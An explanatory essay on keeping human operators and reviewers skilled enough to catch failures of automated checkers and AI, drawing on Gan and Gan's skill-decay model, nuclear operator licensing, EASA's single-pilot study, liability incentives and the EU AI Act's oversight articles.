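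Gan and Gan calculate how many planted errors a useful test needs. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, an organization could tell whether its reviewers catch about half the errors or about nine tenths. At the rate of skill loss Gan and Gan assume, it could not detect the loss from a single period without practice. If each case took 15 minutes, the test would take 50 hours, nearly as long as the minimum time a reactor operator must spend on shift each quarter. Pooling results from several people would help, although it would hide differences between them. The test would also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

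### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organization cannot wait for the machine to fail before training people, because they will make their first decisions before the training has helped. When the machine fails, they need to have enough skill already to manage until the training takes effect.

In Gan and Gan's example, people need a capability of 1 to do the job without their automated checker. They lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and new training doesn't help until four periods after the checker fails. They therefore have to rely on the skill they already have during the period when it fails and the next three.

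| Periods since the checker failed | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

People who start at exactly the required level fall below it one period later. To find the level they need at the start, divide the required level by the share of skill that survives the wait:

Starting level = required level / (share kept each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

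Here the starting level is 1/0.9³, or 1.372. If training took eight periods to help, the starting level would be 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09. Skills that take years to teach therefore need a much larger reserve than skills people can relearn in a week, even if both fade at the same rate.

Extra capability brings diminishing returns in Gan and Gan's model, so a capability of 1.372 does not mean 37 percent more staff or 37 percent more errors caught. To catch 90 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, people working without the checker need a capability of 8.31. If they have exactly that when the checker fails, they will catch only about 81 percent three periods later. To still catch 90 percent by then, they must start at 11.4, or 1.372 times as much, which is enough to catch about 96 percent when the checker fails.

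The reserve can be smaller if qualified help is already on the way or the checker comes back sooner. Doing the work by hand during the interruption may also stop the decline. An organization can also accept more false alarms for a while. If its reviewers are allowed to hold up 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, the capability they need to catch 90 percent of errors falls from 8.31 to 4.26. An organization that can safely stop work may need no reserve at all.

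A minimum standard need not be very expensive. In Gan and Gan's example, requiring that people always be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker adds no cost with either of the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, the requirement adds about 15 percent to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. But the example's periods, costs and rate of skill loss are invented, so an organization would have to measure its own before using the calculation to decide how many people to train.

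### Plants that don't rely on their operators

In 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that relaxes some operator requirements for reactors whose safety does not depend on people. To qualify, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires a plant to meet its safety criteria without human action. Its safety features must be ones that no credible human error could disable and that no equipment failure could credibly require someone to operate by hand.

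Operators at these plants work under a general licence, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). They must still train at the controls or on a simulator and pass requalification examinations, and those who fail must stop work until they retrain and pass. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets no minimum number of shifts, and each plant writes its own programme for keeping operators proficient.

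Cost is one argument for the change. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a group that advocates nuclear power, says operator requirements designed for large plants can become a main cost for smaller or more autonomous ones. To use the lighter rules, a company has to show that the plant is safe without its operators' help, as Bainbridge required for failures too fast for a person to handle. It cannot qualify by showing that its operators have become unreliable.

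### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airlines could save money on long flights by leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. They now carry extra pilots on the longest flights so that two can stay in the cockpit. EASA commissioned a study of the idea, known as extended minimum-crew operations, and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two in today's cockpits.

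A pilot flying alone while the other rests may fall ill or doze off, and has no colleague to notice a mistake or share the work when something fails. The resting pilot may still be groggy when called back. Toilet breaks are also a problem. Most of these risks would remain even if both pilots were in perfect practice, because the second pilot provides more than backup flying skills.

The captain of Flight 447 returned from a rest and never identified the stall, which shows how hard it can be to rejoin a flight in progress. The flight also shows that a second pilot at the controls is not always enough to prevent a crash.

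EASA compared the proposed arrangement with two working pilots, which is the right baseline for a decision about safety, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove one. Its conclusion applies to current cockpits, so better technology could change it. EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which might first make flying safer with two pilots on board.

Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, campaigned against reducing the crew. They have an interest in protecting jobs, but the risks they named also appear in EASA's study. Through a union, people who know the work can raise concerns before an accident happens. But a union might also defend a job that no longer makes anyone safer, so a comparison like EASA's is still needed.

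### What makes an organization pay for practice?

Licensing is the most direct way to keep operators' skills up, because an operator who has not practised is not allowed to work. A nuclear plant that neglects practice therefore runs short of licensed control-room operators long before a reactor fails. An airline that ignored the FAA's 2013 alert faced no comparable consequence. However, licensing maintains only the skills covered by the rules.

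Liability could lead organizations to maintain other skills too, because they would pay for the harm whatever its cause. But they may not pay until many years later. The manslaughter convictions over flight 447 came 17 years after the crash, and the fine was €225,000 for each company. A manager who can save on training this year has little reason to worry about such a small and distant fine, although compensation and a damaged reputation can cost a company far more.

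Liability could also help customers recognize skilled human backup. When AI makes everyone's work look good, a client cannot easily tell which engineer or radiologist would catch its mistakes. Bauer argues that a firm with skilled people can promise to pay for errors and expect to pay less, because its people will prevent more of them. In his model, if the law allows it, the least skilled firms accept no meaningful liability, and more skilled firms accept more.

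This works only if clients can prove that the firm was at fault. If they can do so in half the cases, a promise to repay the loss covers only half of it on average, so the firm would have to promise twice the loss. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce such a payment because they regard it as a penalty. Bauer suggests that a firm could then keep better records to make fault easier to prove. He calibrated the model to several occupations and legal systems but did not estimate the effects of real laws. He also notes that letting clients see a firm's skill is a separate problem from maintaining it.

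Even an organization that pays for all the harm it causes may keep less skill than the public wants. Gan and Gan's organization with the strongest checker bears every loss, yet misses 41.3 percent of errors during interruptions, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. Interruptions are rare enough that keeping less skill saves it money. If a single interruption could cause a disaster, a regulator would have to set a minimum standard, because liability alone would not make that organization keep more skill.

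Bainbridge expected the public to refuse high-risk systems without people in them. Such a refusal may keep operators in place, but it does not ensure that they can still do the job, and passengers cannot see whether a pilot has practised. Robotaxis also suggest that people can come to accept a machine without an operator when it has a good record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

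Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan point out that the act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage without it. A hospital might well violate Article 26 if its doctors could no longer recognize the AI's mistakes, because they would lack the necessary competence. But the hospital might not find out, since the act does not require it to test its doctors without the AI.

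These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Gaube and colleagues, who wrote their framework partly in response to Article 14, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Under their definition, organizations must deliberately appoint and train overseers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an organization applying their definition would have to check more than whether someone clicked "approve".

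Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules for people who review AI work. These reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the AI, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors they need to catch, rather than being a fixed number of hours. A software company could start by setting aside some code changes for engineers to review unaided, including a few with planted faults. That would slow the reviews that companies are automating to save time, and no law yet requires it.
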